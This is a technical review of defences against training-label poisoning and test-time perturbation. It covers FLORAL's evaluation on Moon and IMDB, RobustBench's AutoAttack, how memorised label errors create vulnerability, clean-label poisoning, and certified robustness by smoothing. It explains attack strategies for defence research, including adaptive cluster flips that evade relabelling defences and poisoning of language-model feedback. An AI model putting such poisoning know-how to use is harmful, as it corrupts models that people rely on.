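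FLORAL's advantage is clearer at higher poisoning rates. At 15% poisoning, its final accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 87.1% for the next best method. Its lead was 1.2 percentage points at 20% and 4.7 at 25%. But FLORAL didn't lead in every kernel setting. In the third setting, at 25% poisoning, Curie's final accuracy was 74.4% and FLORAL's was 72.0%.

FLORAL's final accuracy rose from 90.7% with 10% of the training labels flipped to 91.7% with 15% flipped. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the flip rate increases, because an attacker allowed to flip 15% of the labels can choose to flip only 10%. So if FLORAL ran with the same settings at both rates, its worst-case accuracy at 15% is at most 90.7%.

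The settings may well have differed, because Bal and colleagues tried several values of *m* and reported the best-performing one. Small values suited clean labels and larger ones suited heavy poisoning, so a developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't be sure of choosing a good value. If the researchers picked *m* by test accuracy, FLORAL's scores are also somewhat too high, for the same reason that "best" scores are.

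Bal and colleagues set LN-SVM's assumed flip rate to the true poisoning rate and matched the thresholds of Curie and LS-SVM to it. They did this to make these baselines as strong as possible, and it gives them information that a real victim would lack. But a threshold that matches the poisoning rate may not give the highest accuracy. At 15% and 20% poisoning, LS-SVM's best and last scores are identical to the plain SVM's to three decimal places, as they would be if LS-SVM had relabelled nothing. One possible reason is that the flipped points lie together at the edges of the data, so each has neighbours with the same wrong label.

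Within each split, every method starts from the same poisoned labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Bal and colleagues contrast FLORAL's changing labels with the baselines' fixed datasets, but the changes are part of FLORAL's defence and don't mean that it faced a stronger attack.

### Results on film reviews

In the IMDB experiment, Bal and colleagues trained on 20,000 film reviews. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the correct labels, ranked the training reviews by how much their inputs affected its loss, and flipped the labels of the top 10 to 40%. The RoBERTa baseline is fine-tuned on the poisoned labels. The SVM methods, including FLORAL, classify each review from 768 numerical features taken from the last layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, rather than from its text.

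| Labels flipped | FLORAL, last | Plain SVM, last | RoBERTa, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.13% | 91.13% | 91.10% |
| 10% | 90.39% | 90.39% | 90.31% |
| 25% | 88.96% | 88.86% | 86.12% |
| 30% | 88.01% | 87.92% | 83.57% |
| 35% | 87.13% | 86.60% | 80.53% |
| 40% | 86.36% | 85.84% | 77.17% |

All three methods start from nearly the same baseline, so ranking them by final score or by drop gives the same order. At a 40% poisoning rate, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points, but most of that gap is not due to FLORAL's defence, because the plain, undefended SVM beats RoBERTa by 8.7 points. FLORAL adds about 0.5 points to the plain SVM at this rate and nothing at 10%.

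The 8.7 points should be interpreted with caution because they depend on where the features came from. Bal and colleagues do not state whether the RoBERTa model that produced the features had been trained on correct or poisoned labels. They describe one set of features and several sets of labels, which suggests that they used the model fine-tuned on correct labels throughout. If so, the SVM methods had indirect access to the labels that the attacker was supposed to have corrupted, through a model that a real victim would not have. A model trained on correct labels tends to place positive and negative reviews far apart in its last layer, so an SVM can separate them even when many labels are wrong.

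A repeat of the experiment could settle this if it used features from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same poisoned labels, or from one not fine-tuned on film reviews. Until then, the comparison between FLORAL and the plain SVM is more reliable than the comparison with RoBERTa, because both SVMs use the same features.

The choice of flips also put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Bal and colleagues flipped the labels of the reviews that affected a RoBERTa model most, and those reviews may have less effect on an SVM on top of it. The result for the plain SVM therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do by choosing flips to target that SVM.

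At 40%, the published paper gives the plain SVM a best accuracy of 85.74% and a last accuracy of 85.84%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because the best accuracy during training can't be lower than the last. If the last accuracy was really 85.74%, FLORAL's lead would be 0.6 points instead of 0.5, so the error hardly matters here. With 25,000 test reviews, the standard error of a single score is about 0.2 points, so a lead of this size could be real, but it is small enough that the spread between runs would be worth knowing.

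Bal and colleagues' separate comparison on Moon between FLORAL and the smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues has a more serious problem. FLORAL's scores there, 96.3, 95.4 and 77.6% at poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 25%, match its best scores under the alfa attack, not those from the main Moon experiment. The table doesn't name the attack, so the two methods' scores may come from different attacks. The smoothing method also scored at most 55.7% with correct labels, barely better than guessing, and a classifier that inaccurate is of little use for measuring resistance to poisoning.

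### Several attacks and the worst case

Each accuracy in these tables comes from one method of choosing which labels to flip. Like accuracy under perturbation, it is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, apart from sampling error, because other flips could reduce it further. Running more attacks and keeping the lowest result can lower the bound, but doesn't establish how far it is from the true minimum, because a lower bound requires a mathematical certificate.

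Bal and colleagues ran four attacks on Moon: flipping the labels of the furthest points, alfa, alfa-tilt, and LFA, which comes from the paper that introduced LS-SVM. The table gives last accuracy with 25% of labels flipped.

| Method | Furthest points | alfa | alfa-tilt | LFA | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 76.8% | 76.3% | 82.4% | 90.3% | 76.3% |
| LS-SVM | 72.1% | 74.0% | 79.1% | 90.6% | 72.1% |
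| Plain SVM | 71.7% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 82.2% | 71.7% |
| Curie | 69.7% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| LN-SVM | 69.3% | 72.9% | 72.3% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| K-LID | 69.0% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Neural network | 64.7% | 65.8% | 75.0% | 69.5% | 64.7% |
| Network trained on perturbed inputs | 65.5% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 75.3% | 64.5% |

Under LFA, K-LID scored 90.0%, almost as high as FLORAL's 90.3%, but under the furthest-point attack it scored 69.0%, less than the plain SVM. Tests with LFA alone would not have revealed this weakness. LS-SVM came first only under LFA, the attack it was built to resist.

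FLORAL leads the last column by 4.2 points, which is better evidence for it than its lead under any single attack. At 10% poisoning, the same calculation ties FLORAL and Curie at 90.2%. At 25% poisoning, the simplest attack, flipping the furthest points, did the most damage to six of the eight methods, even though ALFA did more damage than it in Xiao and colleagues' experiments with 20 flips. An evaluator can't assume that a more sophisticated attack will be stronger on a new dataset or at a new budget.

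Judged by the lowest score, the network trained on perturbed inputs did no better than the ordinary network. However, Bal and colleagues limited the training perturbations to 8/255 (about 0.03), the usual budget for images. Moon's coordinates run from −2.5 to 2.5, so the simulated attacker could barely move a point.

### Attacks designed against a defence

None of the four attacks was designed to defeat FLORAL. Bal and colleagues call their threat model white-box, meaning that the attacker can see the model's parameters, but this describes the simulated attacker in FLORAL's training, which has access to the weights in every round. The attacker who poisoned the Moon data saw only a linear classifier and chose the flips before FLORAL started. For the handwritten digits, Bal and colleagues used FLORAL's own rule to choose which labels to flip, so they tested FLORAL on the kind of attack it trains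 on. They acknowledge that it may perform differently under other attacks.

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For example, with 20 neighbours and a threshold of 90%, LS-SVM relabels a point if at least 18 of its neighbours have the other label. This rule easily corrects a single flipped label in the middle of a class. If the attacker instead flips a cluster of 40 points, those in the middle of the cluster have the same label as their neighbours, so their wrong labels remain. Near the edge of the cluster, LS-SVM may even change correct labels to wrong ones. An attacker who knows the rule would flip clusters, and a test with scattered flips would not reveal this weakness.

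A similar attack might work against FLORAL, which looks for examples with large weights. Wrong labels get large weights when they disagree with the examples around them, but points in the middle of a tight cluster of flipped labels are easy to fit, so they could end up with small weights and FLORAL would leave them unchanged. To test this conjecture, an evaluator would put FLORAL in the inner part of the two-level problem, so that the search for flips accounts for FLORAL's response to them. This takes a lot of computation, because evaluating one set of flips exactly requires a full training run, and averaging over FLORAL's random choices requires several. Attacking a faster approximation of FLORAL would still be more informative than reusing flips chosen for another model.

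Defences that remove suspicious training data have failed against attacks designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks that add poisoned examples inconspicuous to common data filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same data filters stopped older attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so earlier evaluations had overestimated the filters. The error rates don't carry over to label flips, because these attackers could also insert new inputs. Newer methods for cleaning poisoned data, such as the one in *SAGE* (2026), need the same kind of test.

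Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that every earlier poisoning defence had at least one of three common failings: adaptive attacks easily defeated it, it severely reduced test accuracy, or it protected against only some threat models. In response, they extend adversarial training to poisoned data.

An attacker can also adapt while the model is still learning. Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers*, point out that most work on provable protection assumes a static attacker, who corrupts part of the dataset before training begins. But developers now fine-tune language models on feedback from users they can't necessarily trust, often in repeated rounds. A malicious user can watch how the model changes and adjust their ratings of its answers accordingly. Bose and colleagues extend certificates to such attackers.

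All of Bal and colleagues' poisoned datasets come from static attackers. To test a dynamic attacker, an evaluator would have to let the attacker choose new labels after each model update, up to a total limit, and score the model on the same clean-labelled test set throughout. A fixed poisoned dataset can't simulate this attacker, because the most damaging label in a later round depends on what the model has learned by then.

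## Benchmarks that perturb test inputs, and studies that measure both kinds of robustness

RobustBench tests models against feature perturbations. Researchers submit a trained classifier with fixed weights, and Croce and colleagues attack it themselves with full knowledge of those weights. They use the same norm and perturbation budget for every model in a track.

### How RobustBench scores a model

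The standard attack on the leaderboard, AutoAttack, builds on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an input in small steps that raise the model's loss on the correct label:

new *x* = Π(*x* + α × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)).

For each number in an image, the gradient gives the direction of a small change that raises the loss. The attack moves every number by α in that direction, and Π returns any number outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Suppose a pixel value of 120 may range from 112 to 128 and each step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four steps and stays there.

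AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

1. PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts automatically.
2. The same method with a loss that compares the scores of the classes and does not change if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant. A model therefore cannot blunt this attack just by producing very large scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
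4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, guided only by the model's outputs.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. The first attack causes errors on 250 of them, the second on 30 of the remaining 650, the third on 5 more and the fourth on none. That leaves 615 images that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under all four attacks, so accuracy under perturbation is 61.5%.

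Averaging accuracy over attacks would give a higher score. If one attack breaks 300 of the 900 images and another breaks a different 300, accuracy is 60% under each attack and on average. But an attacker who can try both breaks 600 images, which reduces accuracy to 30%. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

### Restrictions on defences, and adaptive attacks

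Some defences make attacks fail without making the model more robust. For example, a classifier that rounds pixel values can have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though perturbations that cause misclassification still exist. RobustBench therefore accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. Random outputs make gradients noisy and change the meaning of accuracy, since a model may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Solving an optimisation problem for each input makes gradients very slow or difficult to compute.

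Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appear. Until then, testing those defences requires attacks designed for each one.

Even a model that meets all three conditions can resist AutoAttack better than it resists another attack. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under perturbation, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks. This was suspicious because attacks that use a model's gradients should normally do better than Square Attack, which uses only its outputs. They ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

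AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard's column for the lowest known accuracy can also include outside researchers' results, including those from adaptive attacks. For most models, the extra attacks lower accuracy much less than in this case. For example, the top CIFAR-10 model in Croce and colleagues' paper scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after an additional attack.

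### Scores in July 2026

The best score has risen by almost 9 points since then. Bunzel's July 2026 tables cover 186 models in four tracks. The table below shows the model with the highest accuracy under attack in each track, next to the best undefended classifier on the same dataset.

| Track | Models | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
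| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the model most robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best undefended model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the most robust model correctly classifies fewer than half of the images perturbed within the same limit.

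According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard's best result as of July 2026, 75.28%, may therefore be lower than current methods could achieve.

### How the two procedures differ

| | Label poisoning | Feature perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training labels | Test inputs |
| Retraining | A new model for each set of flips | None |
| Unit of the budget | Number or share of training labels | Distance between the original and altered input |
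| Worst case | One set of flips for the whole model | A separate change for each input |
| Cost of a strong attack | Many training runs, or an approximation to them | Repeated predictions and gradients from one model |

The fourth row affects how an evaluator may combine attacks. AutoAttack can count an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds, because an attacker could choose a different attack for each image. With label poisoning, each attack produces a different trained model, so the evaluator should compute each model's accuracy and report the lowest, as in the earlier comparison of four attacks on FLORAL.

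On MNIST, testing one set of label flips by training a network for 60 epochs on 60,000 images takes 3.6 million gradient calculations, 18 times as many as a 20-step PGD attack on all 10,000 test images.

No general conversion exists between a number of flipped labels and a perturbation budget such as 8/255, because the first counts training examples and the second limits how much a test input may change. The two attacks can be compared only by the harm they do, which depends on the model. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, flipping 20% of MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 points and that of a random forest by less than 1. If a certain pixel budget also lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points, the two attacks would be equally harmful to that model, but not necessarily to the random forest.

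Matching the ends of the two scales doesn't make them comparable either. With two classes, flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them. With a pixel budget of 128/255, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Both attacks reduce any classifier to guessing, but that is no reason to treat a quarter of one budget as equivalent to a quarter of the other.

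### Why memorised label errors make a model vulnerable

Wrong training labels can make a model easier to fool with perturbed inputs at test time. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes noisy labels and perturbed inputs as separate research fields that only a few studies had connected.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first papers to connect the two kinds of robustness. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases well. The paper's main theorem is that such a model can still be vulnerable to small perturbations of its test inputs.

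For example, suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always "positive". A training set has 1,000 examples, ten of them mislabelled. A classifier that predicts "negative" at exactly those ten numbers and "positive" everywhere else fits every training label. Its accuracy on new inputs is still 100%, because a new input almost never equals one of the ten.

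If an attacker can move each test input by up to 0.01, each mislabelled example makes every input within 0.01 of it vulnerable, a stretch of length 0.02. If the ten mislabelled examples are placed at random, about 82% of inputs (0.98¹⁰) are more than 0.01 from all of them, so accuracy under perturbation is about 82%. With 100 mislabelled examples, it falls to about 13%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is 100% in both cases.

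More training data makes this worse. At a fixed noise rate of 1%, 1,000 examples contain about ten wrong labels and 10,000 contain about 100. A learner that fits every wrong label drops from 82% with 1,000 examples to 13% with 10,000.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a problem they call toy-MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 64/255. With very little pixel noise, all the examples of a digit looked alike, so the network could not memorise the wrong labels and stayed robust. With the most pixel noise, it could distinguish the examples and fitted every label. For a range of flip rates, its test error then stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply.

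The successful perturbations mostly moved inputs towards mislabelled training examples, as the theorem predicts. They were much rarer early in training, when the network had learned to distinguish the two digits but had not yet learned the wrong labels. Early stopping may therefore protect against perturbations for the same reason that it protects accuracy on unaltered inputs.

When Sanyal and colleagues randomised more labels in the full MNIST dataset, error under perturbation again rose much faster than ordinary test error. They conclude that an attacker could add wrong labels to a dataset to make models vulnerable without lowering their test accuracy. Measuring accuracy after poisoning would not reveal this attack. But wrong labels are not the only cause of vulnerability, and Sanyal and colleagues note that removing them is not enough to make a model robust.

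### How far the theory reaches

The original theorem assumed that much of the data falls into a limited number of small regions, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed this assumption. Let *N* be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs, where ρ is the attacker's budget, and let η be the share of labels flipped at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, any two-class classifier that fits all the training labels has an error under perturbation of at least 25% once the number of training examples reaches

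*m* = (8*N*/η) × ln(2*N*/δ).

For inputs between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, ten balls are enough. With 10% noise and δ = 5%, the guarantee starts at about 4,800 examples.

For images, the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST at a budget of 0.2 the theorem would need at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, yet label noise has a clear effect with 50,000. They also prove that no general theorem can do much better. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and are so far apart that a classifier can fit every wrong label and still resist small perturbations almost everywhere.

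The theorem also fails to match the size of the effect on CIFAR-10. Paleka and Sanyal read two points off an earlier plot for DenseNet121. With 10% label noise, the network reached 80% error at a perturbation budget of 0.004 (about 1/255). With 70% label noise, it reached the same error at 0.001. If the theorem explained these results, 4ᵏ would be about 7, where *k* is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. *k* would then be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs of animals and vehicles.

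So the vulnerability must depend on how networks fit wrong labels, not just on whether they fit them. Paleka and Sanyal suggest a mechanism. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all pixel values, and the training data hardly constrains the network outside that part. A network that fits a mislabelled image might misclassify very few natural images near it, but a much larger region just off the natural images. A small perturbation can then push many test images into that region. Paleka and Sanyal present this as an illustration and conjecture, without proof, that it holds for real networks.

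In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) prove a related result for linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. When the smallest-weight solution that fits all the noisy data is accurate on unaltered inputs, it is vulnerable to perturbation, even if the true rule is not. Penalizing large weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because under certain conditions no single penalty strength makes both the ordinary error and the error under perturbation small.

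### Random, chosen and human label errors

In the experiments on support vector machines, flips chosen by an attacker did far more damage than random flips. The gap can be much smaller for vulnerability to perturbation. Paleka and Sanyal compare random label noise with a poisoner who inserts mislabelled examples at any inputs they like. For each, they measure how much error under perturbation is guaranteed for every classifier that fits all the labels. Random noise guarantees at least half as much error as the poisoner if the test-time attacker gets twice the pixel budget and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. For example, if the poisoner can guarantee 40% error with a pixel budget of 4/255, random flips in a large enough training set guarantee at least 20% at 8/255.

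This is because lowering ordinary accuracy and creating vulnerability require different patterns of flips. An attacker usually needs wrong labels to outnumber correct ones among similar examples to change the prediction for a whole group of reviews, but a single memorised error nearby can be enough to make one review vulnerable. Random flips rarely form a local majority, but they spread over the data and land close to many test inputs.

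Human labelling errors are spread less evenly than random label flips. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks until they fitted every label in relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which each image's label was the majority vote of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, random flips made the networks more vulnerable to PGD attacks than human errors did at the same error rate. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

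The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were also less typical of their class than average. An atypical photograph of a deer has few other photographs near it, so memorising its wrong label makes the model vulnerable on few test images. An experiment with randomly flipped labels may therefore overestimate how much ordinary annotation mistakes increase a model's vulnerability, and underestimate how much an attacker could increase it by mislabelling typical images.

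### Adversarial training on noisy labels

Adversarial training reduces this kind of memorisation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped at random, using either standard or adversarial training for 100 epochs. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the networks began to memorise the wrong labels quickly after about 60 epochs, and by epoch 100 they fitted them as well as the correct ones. With adversarial training, the networks still fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones.

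Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the way adversarial training surrounds each training image with altered copies that carry the same label. Most images near a mislabelled one have correct labels, so their copies fill the space around it and leave the network little room to fit a small region of wrong predictions.

They mainly measured accuracy on unaltered test images. With standard training, accuracy rose and then fell, and it fell further at the higher flip rate. With adversarial training, the fall was much smaller or absent. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks did about as well as they would have with correct labels, but on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still did some harm. These results show that a defence against perturbed test inputs can also reduce the harm from random label errors. The results don't show how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy on perturbed test images.

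A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that. Zhu and colleagues used trained networks to label 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and varied the share of perturbed images from 0% to 100%. A standard network trained on correct labels did best when no images were perturbed, but its accuracy fell sharply once more than 20% were, and its labels were useless when all were. An adversarially trained network with 20% of its training labels flipped was far more robust to the perturbations, and more robust still when it also corrected suspicious labels during training. The experiment didn't include a standard network trained on flipped labels, so it doesn't show how such a network would perform on either clean or perturbed images.

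Researchers counted the PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction for each image to find suspicious labels. Mislabelled images usually needed very few, because nearby images had moved the network's prediction towards a different class. The step count separated correct from wrong labels better than the loss did, particularly when 40% of labels had been changed to one neighbouring class. But rare, correctly labelled images also needed few steps.

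Sanyal and colleagues had seen the same confusion between rare and mislabelled images, and think it partly explains why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. A network that does not memorise an unusual cat also misclassifies similar cats in the test set. In their experiment with a 50-layer network, ordinary test accuracy was 95.25% with standard training, 92.77% with adversarial training at a Euclidean budget of 0.25, and 81.62% at a budget of 1.

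Adversarially trained networks can still fit most of the wrong labels in their training data. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images random labels and trained a network adversarially at a budget of 0.3. It misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, so it fitted almost all the untouched labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have received a wrong label, so the network must also have fitted roughly seven out of every eight wrong labels.

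Training on perturbed inputs can also create label noise. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a perturbed training image keeps the original image's label, even though the perturbation may have made that label less appropriate. The paper uses this mismatch to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed inputs starts to fall during training while accuracy on unperturbed inputs holds steady or keeps rising.

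Most of this research adds noise to datasets whose labels are largely correct. In *Nrat*, Chen, Wang and colleagues instead design adversarial training for datasets that already contain mislabelled examples, which is more realistic for a developer who cannot check every label.

### Perturbed training inputs with correct labels

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied clean-label poisoning by an attacker who wants the trained model to fail on ordinary test images in general rather than on one chosen input. They changed each pixel value in the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8/255, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and measured its accuracy on the unaltered test set.

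| Change to the training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| L2C, an attack that trains a second network to produce the changes | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Each image moved towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Each image moved further into its own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One shared pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
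| One shared pattern per class, towards the correct class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

The last and simplest attack adds one faint random pattern to every training image of a frog, a different one to every image of a ship, and so on. A network can then reach perfect training accuracy by recognising the patterns and ignoring the objects. The test images don't have the patterns, so its test accuracy falls to about 10%, the same as guessing.

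Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points when there is no attack, but raises it by more than 74 points under the attack with shared random patterns. A developer who judged the defence only by the first row, where there is no attack, would miss this benefit. In two rows, the adversarially trained network did slightly better on altered training images than on the originals.

Tao and colleagues also prove why the defence works. If an attacker changes each image by at most 8/255, the original lies within 8/255 of the altered copy. A model that correctly classifies everything within that distance of the altered copy must also classify the original correctly. The ordinary error on the original data therefore cannot exceed the error under perturbation on the altered data. The proof requires the defender's perturbation budget to be at least as large as the attacker's. In separate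 tests with Euclidean budgets, a budget that was too small left much of the damage, while one that was too large lowered accuracy slightly.

The argument fails for flipped labels. If an attacker relabels a frog as a ship, a model that resists perturbations around that image misclassifies the original image and every image close to it. Zhu and colleagues' networks could classify correctly despite random label errors because most nearby labels were correct, but an attacker who flips a whole cluster removes that majority. The results for the perturbation-trained network in Bal and colleagues' experiments are inconclusive on this point because its budget was too small for that dataset.

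Tao and colleagues' timings show that an attack that takes longer to compute isn't necessarily much stronger. L2C, which treats the attack as a nested problem, took 7,412 minutes (just over five days) to prepare the CIFAR-10 training set. The shared random patterns took 0.1 minutes and, in the table, did more damage to the standard network. These times are for changing training images, but searching for the worst label flips involves the same nested problem.

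This table shows ordinary accuracy, although the paper uses perturbations in both the attack and the defence. In another experiment, on photographs of house numbers, Tao and colleagues also attacked the test images. Adding unaltered training examples improved both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under perturbation, but training attacks differed in their effect on the latter, which Tao and colleagues recommend studying further.

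### Whether one score predicts the other

Neither score can safely substitute for the other. In the toy-MNIST experiment, ordinary accuracy stayed close to 100% after random label flips, while accuracy under perturbation fell sharply. RobustBench measures how well a model trained on the original labels handles altered inputs, so a good score doesn't show how accurate the same training method would be on poisoned labels.

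A poisoned model's accuracy on unperturbed test inputs is only an upper limit on its accuracy under perturbation. Two poisoned models that both score 85% on unperturbed inputs could score 60% and 10% on perturbed ones.

The evidence for a positive link is limited to particular defences and attacks. Adversarial training reduced the harm from random label flips and from small changes to training images, so a developer might reasonably try it against either. These results don't show whether methods that rank high on one score also rank high on the other. To test that, researchers could use the training methods behind the 98 CIFAR-10 models to train new models on the same sets of poisoned labels, then compare the rankings. They can't use RobustBench's downloadable models for this test because those models have already been trained.

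A study should report all four cells of the grid when the same attacker could influence both the labels and the inputs. In a spam filter that learns from user reports, for example, spammers can file false reports and also reword their messages. A study should also report all four when it claims that a defence against one attack helps against the other, or when a model fits nearly all of its training labels and some of those labels are probably wrong. A hospital that buys labels from a contractor but makes its own scans may need only the two cells with unaltered inputs.

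Researchers who already study poisoning can fill in the two extra cells with little additional compute, because they have already trained the models. In the MNIST example above, a 20-step attack adds about 6% to the compute for each training run. Researchers who study perturbations need much more, because they have to retrain their models on poisoned labels.

The report should also state the label attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to lower ordinary accuracy tends to concentrate flips where they can move the decision boundary, while one who wants to make the model vulnerable to test perturbations would spread them out to affect as many test inputs as possible. If a study uses the first kind of attack in all its poisoned cells, its fourth cell may greatly underestimate the harm from an attacker who planned from the start to perturb the test inputs as well.

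## Guarantees that cover every possible set of label flips

If an attack lowers a model's accuracy to 70%, some other set of flips might lower it to 40%. To rule this out, researchers try to prove that a prediction would stay the same under every possible set of up to *r* flips, and they call such a proof a certificate. It holds against adaptive attacks, including those not yet invented, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the labels.

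### Stable predictions can be wrong

Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both correct and certified. With *f* for the model trained on the labels as supplied and *f*_ỹ for the one trained on labels ỹ,

certified accuracy at *r* flips = (number of test cases *i* with *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and a proof that *f*_ỹ(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) for every ỹ within *r* flips) / *n*.

The proof doesn't use the test label *y*ᵢ, so it can't show that the prediction is right. Suppose no set of 20 training-label flips could change the classifier's predictions on 1,700 of 2,000 film reviews, but 200 of those predictions are wrong. The certified ratio, which is the share of stable predictions, is 85%. Certified accuracy is 75%, because it counts only the 1,500 stable predictions that are correct. An evaluator without correct test labels could calculate only the certified ratio.

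A program that classifies every review as positive ignores the training labels. For any number of flips, its certified ratio is therefore 100%, and its certified accuracy is 50% if half the reviews are positive. On a balanced two-class task, a certified accuracy below 50% is worse than this program's.

A certificate can also help a developer whose training labels are already poisoned. If the attacker flipped at most *r* labels, the correct labelling is one of those the certificate covers. A prediction certified at *r* flips is therefore the same as the method would have made from the correct labels, although it may still be wrong.

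### Smoothing the training labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by randomised smoothing, a technique first used to protect models from perturbed test inputs by adding random noise to those inputs. They add the noise to the training labels instead. In principle, their method flips each label with probability *q* and trains a classifier on every possible set of labels that could result. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that gets the most votes from these classifiers, with each vote weighted by the probability of the labels that classifier was trained on.

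An attacker's flips change the probabilities of these outcomes only slightly, because the noise might have flipped the same labels anyway. With two classes, if the winning class gets a share *p* of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as

*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / [2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))].

For *p* = 99%, this bound certifies 4 flips at 30% noise and 322 at 47.5% noise. But more noise makes every label more random, so the classifiers agree less and *p* falls. A tighter bound in the same paper certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote.

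Certifying hundreds of flips can require a nearly unanimous vote. By the formula above, certifying 500 flips at 30% noise requires the losing class to have less than one part in 10¹⁴⁷ of the vote, and nobody could train enough models to establish that. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers fitted by least squares. Such a classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so they can calculate an upper limit on the losing class's share without training on any noisy labels.

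The next table shows their results for telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST 1/7), with 13,007 training images. For comparison, they also attacked an undefended neural network.

| Labels flipped | Undefended, accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, 30% noise | Certified accuracy, 47.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.03% | 93.99% | 72.94% |
| 100 | 91.63% | 89.18% | 71.18% |
| 500 | 46.74% | 74.70% | 68.73% |
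| 1,000 | 15.03% | 57.26% | 66.74% |
| 2,000 | 0.65% | 40.89% | 63.78% |

In all three columns, the attacker can choose different flips for each test image. At 500 flips, the smoothed classifier with 30% noise is more robust than the undefended network, because its 74.70% is a lower bound, while the undefended network's 46.74% is an upper bound that a better attack could reduce. At 100 flips, the bounds don't show which is more robust, because the undefended network's true value could be well below 91.63%.

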